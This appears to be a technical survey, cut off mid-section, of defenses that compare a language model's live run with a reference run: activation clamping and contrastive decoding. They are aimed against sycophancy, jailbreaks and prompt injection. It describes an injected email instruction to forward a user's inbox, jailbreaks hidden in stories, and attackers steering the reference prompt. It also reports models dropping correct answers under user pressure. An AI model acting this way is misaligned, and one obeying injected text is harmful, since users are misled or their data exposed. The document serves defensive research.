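# Defenses that compare a language model's run with a counterfactual run: deployment costs and limits

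## What a defense with a counterfactual run does

A defense with a counterfactual run protects a large language model by running it twice, once on the input it received and once on an altered copy from which the defense has removed whatever might mislead the model. The defense then uses the difference between the two runs to correct or block the output. Researchers have built such defenses against sycophancy (a model agreeing with a user who is wrong), jailbreaks and prompt injection. Most of the difficulty lies in the altered copy, because someone has to write it, spend compute running it and have grounds to trust it.

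Suppose a user gives a model a logic puzzle about some neighbours and their pets and asks which pet the Dane owns. The model answers correctly. The user replies that they are pretty sure it is the dog, repeats this twice, more firmly each time, and the model gives in. Yang, Hosseinmardi and colleagues (2026) staged conversations like this in *Beyond the Sycophancy Score*, using eight current models with step-by-step reasoning switched off. By the last turn, the models had adopted the user's wrong answer in 1.3% of conversations about easily checked facts and in 29.7% of those about puzzles where refuting the user takes at least four clues.

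The defense runs the same model on the puzzle again, with the same clues and question but without the user's insistence. The run on the real conversation is the live run, and the second is the reference run. The input to the reference run, called the reference prompt, is the live input with only the harmful influence removed. If the reference run ends in "the cat" and the live run in "the dog", the insistence must have caused the difference, since nothing else changed (apart from chance, where the model picks its words partly at random). Yang and Yeung (2026) built a defense of this kind in *Resist and Update*, a clamp that overwrites part of the live run's internal state with the state from the reference run.

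A reference run yields the answer that the same model would have given without the pressure. That answer may also be wrong, which limits how much such a defense could repair. Yang and colleagues split the hard puzzles by whether a model could solve them without pressure. Models gave in on 3.5% of conversations about puzzles they reliably solved and on 35.5% of those about puzzles they could not solve. When a model could not solve a puzzle, it had no right answer to return to, and a reference run would mostly have produced a different mistake. The study also ran two of the models at maximum reasoning effort, and neither gave in on any puzzle.

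The defense also can't delete everything the user added. *Suppressing Pressure, Amplifying Evidence* (2026) describes a benchmark that presents each question neutrally, with unsupported pressure from the user, with added context that supports a different answer, and with both pressure and context. In the combined version, the model can give its original answer, the answer the user pushes, or the answer the context supports, which the benchmark counts as correct. A model that adopts the user's answer is sycophantic, and one that keeps its original answer despite the context is stubborn. A reference prompt that dropped the context along with the pressure would therefore prevent sycophancy but make the model stubborn.

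### Jailbreaks and injected instructions

A jailbreak is a prompt written to make a model do something its developer trained it to refuse, for instance by putting a request for dangerous instructions inside a story. The user is the attacker here. A reference prompt for this case might keep the request and remove the story, leaving a plain request that the model would normally refuse.

In an indirect prompt injection, a third party rather than the user attacks an agent, a model that can use tools such as a browser or a mailbox. For example, a user asks an agent to summarise the morning's email, and one message contains a line telling the assistant to forward the whole inbox to a stranger. The model receives the user's request and the email as one sequence, and it may obey the line as if the user had written it. The email is an untrusted span, meaning input that an outsider may have written.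 A reference prompt for the agent would keep the user's request and leave out the span or replace it with something harmless.

### What happens inside one run

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In one forward pass, the model runs the tokens through all its layers and computes a score, called a logit, for every token that could come next. A standard formula turns the logits into probabilities. At each layer, the model also computes a vector of numbers for each token, and these vectors are called activations.

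The most important of them belong to the residual stream, a running sum that every layer reads from and adds to. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internal workings of models, write one layer's step as

$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}) + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell)$$

Here $h_{\ell-1}$ is the residual stream after the previous layer, and $h'_\ell$ is the sum of the first two terms. Attention (Attn) moves information from one token position to another, and the multi-layer perceptron (MLP) then transforms each position separately. Each layer only adds to the residual stream, so at any depth the stream equals the original encoding of the tokens plus everything the layers so far have added. Overwriting the stream at one layer and position therefore replaces the whole sum there, and the later layers compute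 from the new value.

A language model produces a whole answer over many forward passes, in two phases. In the prefill phase, the model processes the entire prompt in parallel and produces the first token of its answer (Jin, Luo and colleagues, 2026, *Accelerating Cross-Model LLM Inference via Attention Map Reuse*). It also stores a key vector and a value vector for each token in each attention layer. Later tokens need these vectors, together called the KV cache, to attend to earlier tokens. In the decode phase, the model generates the rest of the answer one token at a time, reading the cache at each step instead of processing the prompt again. Prefill is usually limited by the speed of computation, and decode by the time it takes to load the model's weights and the cache from memory.

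Serving systems can keep the cache of a prompt's opening and reuse it for another request to the same model that begins identically, which is called prefix caching. A live prompt and its reference prompt can therefore share a cache up to the first token at which they differ. From that token on, the model has to compute separate keys and values, even for words that appear in both prompts, because a token's activations depend on what came before it. During decoding, once the two answers differ, later tokens at the same position in each answer no longer correspond.

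### Activation patching in the laboratory

Researchers compared runs this way to study language models well before anyone tried to use the comparison as a defense. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2023) describes the method, called activation patching, as three runs. In the clean run, the model gets a prompt such as "The Eiffel Tower is in", and the researcher saves its activations. In the corrupted run, the model gets "The Colosseum is in" and answers "Rome". In the patched run, the model gets the Colosseum prompt again, but the researcher replaces one activation with its saved value from the clean run. If the model now answers "Paris", that activation carries information about which landmark the sentence is about.

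The usual yardstick is the logit difference (LD), the score for "Paris" minus the score for "Rome". To make results comparable, researchers express it as the share of the gap between the clean and corrupted runs that the patch closes:

$$\frac{LD_{\text{patched}} - LD_{\text{corrupted}}}{LD_{\text{clean}} - LD_{\text{corrupted}}}$$

Suppose the difference is +4 in the clean run, −4 in the corrupted run and +2 in the patched run. The patch has then closed six points of the eight-point gap between the corrupted and clean runs, so its score is 0.75.

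Patching can be done in two directions. Copying a clean activation into the corrupted run tests whether that piece of state is sufficient to restore the clean behaviour. Copying a corrupted activation into the clean run tests whether the clean activation is necessary for the behaviour. The two tests can give different results. If a behaviour requires two components working together, corrupting either one breaks it, but restoring only one doesn't bring it back. If the components can stand in for each other, restoring one is enough, and corrupting one has no visible effect. Barez and colleagues point out that many behaviours run along several redundant pathways. A defense copies clean activations into the live run, which takes the place of the corrupted run, and if it restores too few components, the harmful influence may still get through by another pathway.

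Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *When Truth Is Overridden*, applied the method to sycophancy. They gave seven open models, most with around seven billion parameters, multiple-choice questions in two versions. One was plain, and the other opened with a sentence like "I believe the right answer is B", where the user's choice was always wrong. The models agreed with the user 63.7% of the time on average. This is far above the rates for current models on simple facts, although here the user gave the opinion before the model had answered. For two of the models, they then swapped activations between the versions. In Llama 3.1 8B, moving the plain run's activations into the opinion run cut sycophancy by 36%. The reverse swap raised sycophancy to 47%, even though the prompt contained no opinion.

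So the state at layer 32, Llama's last, carries the preference for the user's answer. The swap gives less evidence about where the preference arises, because nearly all the computation is over by that layer. To locate where it arises, Wang and colleagues decoded each layer's state into a provisional answer, which shifted towards the user's opinion at around layer 19.

### Why the laboratory has its reference for free

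All these experiments depend on a pair of prompts that differ in one known respect, and researchers have such pairs because they write them. Zhang and Nanda recommend replacing the key words with similar ones of the same token length, so that every position in one prompt has a counterpart in the other. Sometimes the data already come in pairs. The software library *reward-lens* (2026), built for studying the models that score answers during training, takes its clean and corrupted inputs from preference data, where each prompt has a preferred and a rejected answer.

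When no natural pair exists, researchers also have to make one. *CircuitKIT* (2026), a toolkit for this kind of research, can generate the corrupted half automatically and check its length, label and meaning. One error it looks for is a corruption that leaves the answer unchanged. If the corrupted half were only a paraphrase, for example, both runs would have the same correct answer, and the comparison would show nothing useful without anyone noticing.

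The choice of prompt pair also limits what the comparison can detect. In *Attribution Patching*, Nanda discusses two sentences that differ only in whether John or Mary hands over a bag. Patching between them traces how the model keeps track of who is who, but not how it recognises that a name should come next, since both prompts call for a name. *When Models Decide and When They Bind* (2026) makes the stronger claim that the corrupted prompt "essentially defines the task". The method of corruption can also change the findings. Zhang and Nanda found that the layers that seemed to store a fact stood out two to five times as sharply when the key words were corrupted with random noise instead of swapped. They suspect that the noise pushes the model into states that never occur in ordinary use.

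The reference prompt therefore determines what a defense counts as harmful influence. The defense treats anything the reference prompt leaves out as suspect and cannot detect the influence of anything it keeps. A researcher who chooses a poor reference prompt can look at the results, rewrite the pair of prompts and start again, but a deployed system gets only one version of each request, from an unknown user, and has to answer it.

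### What a live system adds

Outside the laboratory, three conditions have to hold before any comparison is worth making.

The defense needs a reference prompt for each request. Yang and Yeung say their method is for cases with a "constructible reference", where one can cut out the text that applies pressure and leave the evidence in place. Many real messages can't be separated this way. For example, a user who writes "my doctor told me it's the other drug, so stop arguing" has put possible evidence and pressure into one sentence.

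The second run must add little enough compute and delay to be practical in deployment. Laboratory experiments can use much more compute because no user is waiting for the result. Nanda calculates that patching every attention head of GPT-2 XL at every position of a 100-token prompt takes 120,000 forward passes. A live defense needs only one extra run per request, but it must do this for every request while a user or agent waits. Steering vectors, which are fixed directions that developers compute in advance and add to the activations, are attractive mainly because they need no reference run.

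An attacker must not control the reference run. A defense builds its reference prompt from input that the attacker may have helped write, a risk that interpretability experiments don't face because nobody is trying to defeat them. If the injected instruction survives into the reference prompt, both runs go wrong in the same way, and the defense misses the attack because it finds no difference between them. Cutting more of the input reduces this risk but also removes more of what the user legitimately supplied, which makes the reference run a poorer guide to what the model should have done.

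Once the designer has a usable reference prompt, they still have to decide what to compare between the runs. A defense can compare activations and replace some of the live run's activations with the corresponding ones from the reference run. It can compare next-token probabilities and use the differences to adjust how the live run chooses each token. Or it can compare actions by having an agent repeat a step with part of its input masked and checking whether the agent still makes the same tool call.

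## Overwriting activations with those of a reference run

Yang and Yeung's clamp against sycophancy got perfect scores on their own benchmark, partly because the edit suits the benchmark's scoring method. In other studies, patching has repaired as few as 7% of sycophantic answers.

### The same disagreement as evidence and as pressure

Yang and Yeung use two scores, because a test that only penalized changed answers would give its best score to a model that never changes its answer. *Resist* is the share of cases in which the model keeps its answer when the user only applies pressure. *Update* is the share in which it changes to the answer that new evidence supports.

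The right response in their benchmark can be calculated. Each episode has a hidden fact with two possible values, equally likely at the start. The prompt lists clues and how strongly each one favours either value, so Bayes' rule gives the exact probabilities. A user then offers an opinion, and the prompt includes the user's reliability.

Suppose the clues favour A by three to one and the user says B. If the user is right nine times out of ten, the testimony favours B by nine to one. The combined odds are then three to one for B, so the model should switch. If the user is right only half the time, the testimony carries no information, and the model should stay with A however firmly the user insists. Only the user's stated reliability determines whether the disagreement counts as evidence, so its wording can be the same in both cases.

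The main test model was Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open model with seven billion parameters. Under pressure alone, it dropped its answer in 77% of episodes, and the three-billion-parameter version did so in 91%. Changing the prompt's style or the user's prestige had almost no effect. New evidence moved the larger model to the other answer in 98% of episodes. However, it was poor at discounting unreliable users, adopting a user's view 54% of the time even when the prompt described that user as no more accurate than a coin toss.

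### Where the model holds its answer

To find the state to copy, Yang and Yeung paired episodes in which the model gave opposite answers. They copied the residual stream from one episode to the other at the decision position, where the model has finished any reasoning and is about to state its answer. At layer 24 of 28, this made the model give the other episode's answer in 95% of cases. Copying from an episode with the same answer changed the answer in only 3% of cases, so the disturbance caused by copying doesn't explain the effect on its own. The effect appeared abruptly between layers 23 and 24.

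They then tested how much of the vector they needed to copy. The residual stream of such a model has thousands of dimensions, but one can limit the edit to a subspace, the part of the vector that lies along a few chosen directions. The answer transferred more reliably as they copied more directions, up to about 16, where the transfer score was 0.93, and copying more than that added little.

Their test of whether the model needs this particular subspace was less conclusive. Erasing information across layers 24 to 27 reduced accuracy to 53%, about chance, but erasing a random subspace of the same size did equal damage. Better evidence comes from splitting the clamp's edit, which is the difference between the reference state and the live state, into the part inside the subspace and the part outside it. When the researchers gave both parts the same length, the inside part alone produced a resist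 score of 0.90, compared with 0.38 for the outside part alone.

### The overwrite

The model first runs on the reference prompt, which keeps the clues and any reliable testimony and omits the pressure. In the benchmark this is easy, because the researchers wrote each part of the prompt as a separate variable. The defense saves the residual stream at the decision position in layers 24 to 27. It then runs the model on the live prompt and replaces the state at the same layers. If $h_\ell^{\text{live}}$ and $h_\ell^{\text{ref}}$ are the residual streams of the two runs at layer $\ell$, the full-vector edit is

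$$h_\ell^{\text{live}} \leftarrow h_\ell^{\text{ref}}, \qquad \ell = 24, \dots, 27$$

The subspace edit moves the live state towards the reference only along the 16 directions:

$$h_\ell^{\text{live}} \leftarrow h_\ell^{\text{live}} + U U^{\top}\left(h_\ell^{\text{ref}} - h_\ell^{\text{live}}\right)$$

The columns of the matrix $U$ are 16 perpendicular directions of length one, and multiplying a vector by $UU^{\top}$ keeps only the part that lies in the subspace they span. In two dimensions, with the first axis as the subspace, a live state of (3, 5) and a reference state of (−2, 1) give (−2, 5), with the first number taken from the reference run and the second from the live run. *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) gives a more general form of this swap, which first applies a learned change of coordinates.

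Neither edit requires anyone to choose a strength. If the pressure has not affected the answer, the two states are nearly the same along the relevant directions, so the edit changes almost nothing. A steering vector, by contrast, shifts the activations the same way for every input, even when nothing has gone wrong.

Yang and Yeung compared the clamp with several other methods on Qwen2.5-7B:

| Method | Resist | Update | Episodes |
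|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 0.28 | 0.88 | 300 |
| Fixed steering vector | 0.53 | 0.57 | 40 |
| Contrasting next-token probabilities | 1.00 | no comparable score | 200 |
| Fine-tuning on resistance only | 1.00 | 0.01 | 125 |
| Clamp, 16 dimensions | 0.88 | 0.90 | 300 |
| Clamp, full vector | 1.00 | 1.00 | 300 |

Fine-tuning on resistance taught the model never to change its answer. Contrasting next-token probabilities also removed every change under pressure, but it distorted the model's response to real evidence. As the contrast's strength increased, the error in the model's probabilities after new evidence grew from 0.026 to 0.17. Steering was tested on only 40 episodes, but even the top of the 95% interval for its resist score, 0.67, is far below the clamp's score. A trained version of the clamp that needs no reference run also does worse than the two-run original.

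The perfect score of the full-vector clamp follows largely from its design. Layers 24 to 27 are the last layers of a 28-layer model, so once the defense has overwritten them, the model has almost nothing left to compute at that position and gives the reference run's answer. Resist measures agreement with the answer the model gives without pressure, which is the same answer. A developer who needed only this answer could use the reference run's output directly. Yang and Yeung call the result an upper bound for cases in which someone can construct the reference, and don't claim that it is a deployable solution. The 16-dimensional clamp is more informative because the live run keeps most of its own state and takes little more than the answer from the reference.

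That smaller clamp also worked when the prompt expressed reliability differently. One test replaced the number with a track record, such as eight correct answers to the last ten calibration questions, and the clamp scored 0.91 on resist and 1.00 on update. It still scored 0.90 and 0.96 with an added label that contradicted the track record, so its performance didn't depend only on the word "reliable".

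### Natural questions, and a reference from the wrong question

The benchmark's episodes are artificial, so Yang and Yeung repeated the test on SycophancyEval, a collection by Sharma and colleagues in which a user challenges the model's answers to ordinary questions. They used 300 multiple-choice questions for each of three models and edited the same layers they had identified on the benchmark. Without the clamp, Qwen2.5-7B gave in 58% of the time, Mistral-7B 82% and Llama-3.1-8B 90%. With the full-vector clamp, none of them gave in. Yang and Yeung also computed a 16-dimensional subspace from half of the questions and tested it on the other half, where resist was between 0.79 and 0.95.

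The clamp works because of what the reference run contains about the question, and a disturbance of the same size does not have the same effect. A large edit near the end of the model might have moved it off the user's answer whatever the edit contained, so the researchers also clamped each live run to the reference run of a different question. Resist fell to between 0.33 and 0.38. A random vector of the same length gave similar scores, 0.31 to 0.39.

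The control scores are still above the rates at which Mistral and Llama kept their answers without the clamp, 18% and 10%. This is roughly what one would expect if the wrong reference carries over the other question's letter, which sometimes matches the model's original answer by chance. The control implies that a provider can't compute one reference in advance and reuse it for every question, but it doesn't show that the reference answer is correct.

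To measure update, the researchers took questions that the models had answered wrongly and supplied a reliable correction while the user pushed a different wrong option. The clamp raised how often the model followed the correction from 62% to 84% in Qwen, from 57% to 68% in Mistral and from 73% to 87% in Llama. The questions were natural, but the corrections were less so. About a third were worked solutions from the dataset, and the rest only attributed the answer to a reliable source. Given a worked solution, Mistral followed it in 18% of cases without the clamp and in 37% with it. That gain was not statistically significant, and removing pressure does not help much if the model makes little use of the evidence in the first place.

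All the models had between three and eight billion parameters, and the researchers did not test larger ones.

### Weaker results from smaller patches

Other attempts to correct sycophancy by patching have copied less of the state, and most have achieved less. Wang and colleagues edited a single layer and cut Llama's sycophancy by 36%. They also had no condition with genuine evidence, so nobody knows whether the patched model could still change its answer for a good reason. *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (2025) reports a better figure, with the small model Gemma 2 2B avoiding sycophancy 86% of the time when patched at inference. Its results favoured editing all layers over editing one.

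Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026), in *Many Biases, One Circuit*, used multiple-choice questions that a model answers correctly until a cue in the prompt, such as "I think the answer is B", makes it switch to the cued answer. They ranked the model's attention heads, the parallel units that make up an attention layer, by how many switches each one reversed on its own. They then simultaneously replaced the outputs of the top eight heads with their outputs from the prompt without the cue. In three models with seven to nine billion parameters, this reversed 69% to 92% of switches, while random sets of eight heads reversed at most 8%.

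The method did much worse on open trivia questions, where the user states a wrong belief and there are no options to choose from. The stated belief flipped 154 of Gemma-2-2b's 218 correct answers and 56 of Llama-3.1-8B's 220. Patching the heads reversed 15.6% of the flips in Gemma and 7.1% in Llama, while patching random sets of heads reversed up to 7.1% in Gemma and 5.4% in Llama. The effect in Gemma is small but looks real. In Llama, patching reversed four answers, one more than the best random set, though patching a subset of Llama's heads reversed ten.

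The choice of heads probably explains part of the drop. Gupta and colleagues selected them on questions with lettered options, and some of these heads mostly attend to the letter that the cue names, which an open question doesn't have. The result suggests that a few components chosen on one kind of task may be unreliable on another. It is much weaker evidence about copying the whole state at the answer position, which is a far larger edit. The same heads did transfer to conversations in which a user challenges a correct answer in a second turn, where patching them reversed 75% of Gemma's retractions and 44% of Llama's.

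Gupta and colleagues also measured how much accuracy Gemma loses when good suggestions are suppressed along with bad ones. They reduced the model's attention to the cue to a tenth of its normal weight, instead of patching. This removed 75% of the flips that wrong cues had added and 76% of the accuracy that correct cues had added.

### Prompts whose tokens do not line up

To copy a state from one run to another, a defense has to match token positions between the two runs. Deleting a sentence shifts every token after it, and rewriting one may leave its tokens with no exact counterpart. Researchers often avoid the problem by choosing cases where the positions line up, which a deployed defense can't do. For example, *Spontaneous Context Restoration* (2026) excludes every pair of prompts with different token counts from its patching analysis.

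When the two prompts differ only by one inserted block, the defense can pair the remaining tokens by content. *Logical Judgments Under Pressure* (2026) does this for prompts with a prefix of $m$ extra tokens, where token $i$ of the original corresponds to token $i+m$ of the longer version. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026) handles prompts whose sections vary in length but have fixed headings. It pairs the headings and then stretches or shrinks the stretch between them. If a section runs from $a$ to $b$ in one prompt and from $a'$ to $b'$ in the other, position $p$ corresponds to

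$$p' = a' + \frac{p-a}{b-a}\,(b'-a')$$

rounded to a whole token. Ordinary users don't write under fixed headings, so this would help mainly with prompts that an application assembles from a template.

Jailbreaks are harder, because a role-play story may share few words with the plain request behind it. Kumar and Ahuja (2026), in *Minimal, Local, Causal Explanations for Jailbreak Success in Large Language Models*, repeated or skipped tokens of the plain request until it was as long as the jailbreak, and paired the chat-template tokens after each request one to one. They acknowledge that this scheme is arbitrary, but others gave similar results. Using it, they made a Llama model refuse again with an average of six small changes to its activations, each along one direction at one token. Earlier methods routinely failed even after 20. Kumar and Ahuja were explaining known jailbreaks, so they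 had the original harmful request for comparison, but a defense would have to infer it from the story.

Padding the shorter prompt with filler tokens is another option, but the padding can change the answer. *From Reasoning to Answer* (2025) controls for this by discarding samples in which aligning the prompts moved the logit difference too far, but a live system can't do this either.

The simplest solution is to edit only the end of the prompt, where both versions have the same tokens. The clamp does this by editing one position. *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* uses a similar restriction in training. It matches activations only over the longest ending that both prompts share, because matching them at every position was unstable.

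Whether overwriting activations only at the end of the prompt is enough depends on the layer. In an early layer, much of the information about the pressure is still at the tokens that express it, so if the defense corrects only the last token, later attention layers can read the pressure from the live prompt again. By the late layers, the last token's activations already contain the information used for the answer. In one set of 24 cases with a Gemma model, *Logical Judgments Under Pressure* found that copying activations at the answer token alone undid about 1% of the change in the answer's score, while copying them at all prompt tokens undid 79%. Similarly, Kumar and Ahuja's edits relied most on the tokens of the request in earlier layers and almost exclusively on punctuation and the chat template in later ones. A late edit at the end of the prompt is therefore easy to align, but by then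 the model has done most of its computation under the attacker's or user's influence.

### Runs that part ways during generation

The clamp acts at a single position, just before a short answer. In a longer answer, the two runs' positions stop corresponding as soon as the runs produce different words.

This can happen at the first generated token, even when the prompts are identical. In *Hallucination as Trajectory Commitment*, Akarlar (2026) gave 61 prompts to the small model Qwen2.5-1.5B and sampled 20 completions of each. For 27 of the prompts, the model produced both correct and false completions, each at least twice. The correct and false runs had the same internal state until the model picked its first token, and in 23 of the 25 cases analysed, their next-token probabilities diverged immediately afterwards.

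Akarlar then copied the state of one layer from a correct run into a false run just after the split. At the best layer, this corrected the answer in 33.3% of trials, compared with 10.4% for sampling again. Copying from a false run into a correct one spoiled the answer in up to 87.5% of trials. Correction is probably harder because the wrong word stays in the text and in the KV cache, and later tokens continue to attend to it. Akarlar also argues that correction takes patches over several steps, because success rose from 12.5% with one patched step to 33.3% with four. This evidence is shaky because what appears to be the same one-step patch succeeds in 29.2% and 33.3% of trials elsewhere in the paper, and each figure comes from only 24 trials.

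A defense could instead patch activations only while the model reads the prompt, then let it write without patching. *When Built-in Thinking Helps and Hurts* (Senthil Kumar, 2026) tested this kind of patching on Qwen3 models, which can either reason before answering or answer directly. The tests used instructions that a model followed in one mode and broke in the other. Each patch copied the output of one component in one layer from the successful run to the failed one, for all the prompt tokens that could be paired. The model then wrote its whole answer again.

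At least one patch repaired the failure in 52% of cases where the instruction concerned exact form, such as using no commas, and in 31% of cases where it required planning across the whole answer, such as writing a set number of words. In the planning cases, the successful run had reasoned before answering, and a patch to the prompt can't supply reasoning that happened after the prompt. Both figures are also generous to patching, because they count a failure as repaired if any patch in a search over all layers worked, while a defense has to choose its patch before it sees the result.

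Feeding the live run's words to the reference run as they appear would make the positions match again, but the reference run would then be continuing a text that might already contain the harmful answer.

### States that no prompt produces

Even a well-aligned patch can leave the model in a state it would never reach on its own. The full-vector edit copies a vector that a real prompt produced, but the cache still holds the keys and values of the live prompt, including those from the text that applies pressure. The subspace edit mixes the two runs even within a single vector. In the earlier example, (3, 5) and (−2, 1) were both natural states, but (−2, 5) may not be.

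Grant and colleagues prove that such mixtures can fall outside the natural range. Suppose all natural states lie within a disc of radius $r$ around zero. The points $(r, 0)$ and $(0, r)$ are both on its edge, but combining the first coordinate of $(r, 0)$ with the second coordinate of $(0, r)$ gives $(r, r)$, which is outside the disc at a distance of $r\sqrt{2}$ from the centre. The same can happen with any shape except a box whose sides run parallel to the axes. The researchers also tested three common intervention methods on trained networks, and each produced states that differed from natural ones by more than natural states differ from each other.

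Such a departure is often harmless. Later layers may not use the changed dimension, or the state may remain on the same side of the boundary between two answers. But Grant and colleagues built a small network in which an edit produces the intended answer by activating a unit that is off for every natural input. This would mislead an interpretability researcher about how the network normally works, but it might not matter to someone running a defense, as long as the output is right.

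Their second example is more worrying for a defense because the edit appears to do nothing in one context but changes the answer in another. After the edit, a signal from the context that would normally change the network's answer at a strength of 1 does so at 0.75. Ruling out such dormant effects would require testing the edit in every possible context, which Grant and colleagues consider infeasible. Yang and Yeung's controls show that the content of the reference matters, but they don't measure how far the clamped states are from natural ones.

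*Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* (Mishra, Khashabi and Liu, 2026) gives a more general proof for steering vectors. Prompts consist of discrete tokens, so the states they can produce are isolated points in a continuous space. Adding a vector to one of these points almost surely gives a state that no other prompt produces. Even a vector chosen to match another prompt's state exactly leads to a mismatch at the next token. The theorem does not cover copying a whole state. It also concerns only exact matches, so even a tiny, harmless shift would count as unnatural.

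Akarlar's patched runs give a rough idea of how patching can fail. At the layer where correction worked best, 12.5% of the runs gave neither the correct answer nor the false one, and at another layer 25% did. Some of these outputs were incoherent or off topic.

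## Contrasting next-token probabilities under two prompts

A defense can compare the two runs' predictions without changing their activations. At each step of an answer, it combines the two runs' logits, picks the next token and appends it to both runs. Researchers call this contrastive decoding or, when one model runs under two prompts, classifier-free guidance. It avoids two difficulties of overwriting activations. The defense doesn't have to match token positions, since both runs score the same vocabulary, and the runs' answers can't diverge, since both continue the same partial answer. Bi, Ge and colleagues (2026) warn in *PromptCD*, a recent version of the method, that the comparison would soon become meaningless without this shared text.

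The operator also writes the second run's prompt to add a harmful influence, whereas a clamp's reference prompt leaves it out. The first run gets a system prompt (standing instructions placed before the user's message) that calls for safe behaviour. The second gets an opposite prompt, such as an instruction to answer any request, however dangerous. The defense then steers the answer away from whatever the opposite prompt makes more likely.

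### The subtraction, with three tokens

If $\ell_{\text{safe}}(v)$ and $\ell_{\text{opp}}(v)$ are the logits of token $v$ under the two prompts, the combined logit is

$$\ell(v) = (1+a)\,\ell_{\text{safe}}(v) - a\,\ell_{\text{opp}}(v) = \ell_{\text{safe}}(v) + a\,\big(\ell_{\text{safe}}(v) - \ell_{\text{opp}}(v)\big)$$

The number $a$ sets the strength of the contrast. At $a = 0$ the model simply answers under the safe prompt.

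Suppose a jailbreak asks for something dangerous, and the model chooses the first word of its answer from three candidates. The highest combined logit in each column is in bold.

| Token | Safe prompt | Opposite prompt | $a=0$ | $a=0.5$ | $a=1$ | $a=2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Sure" | 3.0 | 4.0 | **3.0** | 2.5 | 2.0 | 1.0 |
| "Sorry" | 2.5 | 1.5 | 2.5 | **3.0** | **3.5** | 4.5 |
| "purple" | −1.0 | −5.0 | −1.0 | 1.0 | 3.0 | **7.0** |

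With the safe prompt alone, "Sure" is still the most likely first token, and "Sorry" overtakes it only once $a$ exceeds 0.25. At $a = 2$, the model starts its answer with "purple", which was very unlikely under the safe prompt but even less likely under the opposite one. PromptCD prevents this by considering only tokens whose probability under the safe prompt is at least a set fraction of the top token's. Here "purple" is about 2% as likely as "Sure", so a cutoff of 10% would exclude it.

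The technique predates its use as a defense. Contrastive decoding originally subtracted a weak model's predictions from a strong model's to make text less generic and repetitive, according to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026). Classifier-free guidance comes from image generation, where the second prompt might read "bad quality, deformed". Language model providers have not widely adopted this guidance, according to *Guidance Contrastive Token Credit Assignment for Discrete Policy Optimization* (2026). In early 2024, a method named ROSE applied the subtraction to safety, using a hand-written opposite system prompt.

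### Adversarial Contrastive Decoding

A hand-written opposite prompt may not bring out much of a model's harmful behaviour, which leaves little to subtract. *Adversarial Contrastive Decoding* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) therefore optimized both prompts. The peer-reviewed version is *Safety Alignment of Large Language Models via Contrasting Safe and Harmful Distributions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026).

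Their prompts are soft prompts, sequences of vectors that enter the model where word embeddings normally would, so an optimizer can adjust them in small steps. The safeguarding prompt starts as a common system prompt asking for helpful and harmless answers, and the adversarial prompt starts as the same text with the key words replaced by their opposites.

For training data, ChatGPT wrote 100 harmless and 100 harmful instructions. An uncensored Llama 2 model answered each one under a safe prompt, an opposite prompt and no prompt, and ChatGPT labelled each of the 600 responses as a refusal or an acceptance. The optimizer then minimizes this loss for the safeguarding prompt:

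$$\mathcal{L} = -\mathbb{E}_{\text{refused}}[\log p] \;-\; \mathbb{E}_{\text{answered}}[\log(1-p)] \;-\; \mathbb{E}_{\text{harmless}}[\log p]$$

Here $p$ is the probability the model gives to each token of a recorded response. The first term makes refusals of harmful instructions more likely, the second makes compliant answers to them less likely, and the third preserves normal answers to harmless instructions. For the adversarial prompt, refusals and compliant answers swap places in the first two terms. The third term stays the same, so on harmless requests the two runs should give similar probabilities and the subtraction should change little. The model's weights stay fixed, and the optimization takes less than three minutes per model.

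When the model answers a user, the defense computes $\ell_{\text{safe}} - \alpha\,\ell_{\text{opp}}$ with $\alpha = 0.5$. This ranks tokens exactly as the earlier formula does with $a = 1$, because dividing that formula by $1+a$ gives the same expression with $\alpha = a/(1+a)$.

Zhao and colleagues tested seven open models with 7 to 13 billion parameters on 100 harmful requests from each of five benchmarks, and ChatGPT judged the answers. With only a hand-written safe prompt, 71.4% of answers were harmless. Subtracting a run with a hand-written opposite prompt raised this to 84.4%, and the optimized prompt pair raised it to 92.4%. Models with little safety training gained most. The uncensored Llama 2 model rose from 50.4% to 92.2%, while Vicuna-13B and Mistral-7B started above 92% and gained about five points, roughly as much as they gained from the hand-written contrasts.

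Much of the defense's effect seems to come from the safeguarding prompt. When Zhao and colleagues subtracted the adversarial run from a run with no system prompt, only 10% to 23% of the answers from two uncensored models were harmless. The subtraction apparently amplifies a tendency to refuse that the safeguarding prompt has to supply. Safety rose and then fell as $\alpha$ increased. They attribute the fall to the suppression of good candidate tokens and recommend an $\alpha$ of 0.4 or 0.5.

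The defense also raised Mistral-7B's share of harmless answers under two known jailbreak prompts, from 21% to 75% for a role-play prompt and from 44% to 96% for one that forbids the usual phrases of refusal. Neither prompt was an adaptive attack, meaning one designed with knowledge of the defense. On ordinary instructions, three models' average win rate against an older OpenAI model fell by two percentage points, mostly because Guanaco-7B's dropped from 92% to 85%.

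### Mixed results in 2026

More recent tests show that the benefit varies greatly between models. *TERM* (Dang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested ROSE against seven kinds of jailbreak. The share of attacks blocked rose from 38% to 80% in Llama 3.1 8B and from 30% to 51% in Gemma-2-9B, but only from 41% to 45% in Qwen2.5-7B. The Llama model also refused more harmless requests (9.5%, up from 5.6%). The choice of prompts and attacks probably matters too. Bi and colleagues used their own pair of prompts and a different set of attacks, and raised the share blocked by Qwen2.5-7B from 18% to 76%, though Mistral-7B reached only 39%.

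ROSE can make a model worse at refusing undisguised harmful requests, even when it helps against jailbreaks. Si, Li and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Study of Training-Free Methods for Trustworthy Large Language Models*, found that it cut the success of two automated jailbreaks on Llama 3.1 8B from 58% to 14% and from 71% to 21.5%. But refusals of undisguised harmful requests also fell, from 90.5% to 83% on that model and from 88% to 70% on the 70B version. Si and colleagues suspect that unsafe answers are hard to elicit from these models. If the opposite prompt is so blatant that the model refuses more firmly under it, the subtraction would lower the score of refusing.

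The subtraction, which was meant to remove harmful answers, lowered the smaller model's accuracy on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge, from 45% to 28.5%, close to the 25% expected from guessing.

### What two fixed prompts cannot isolate

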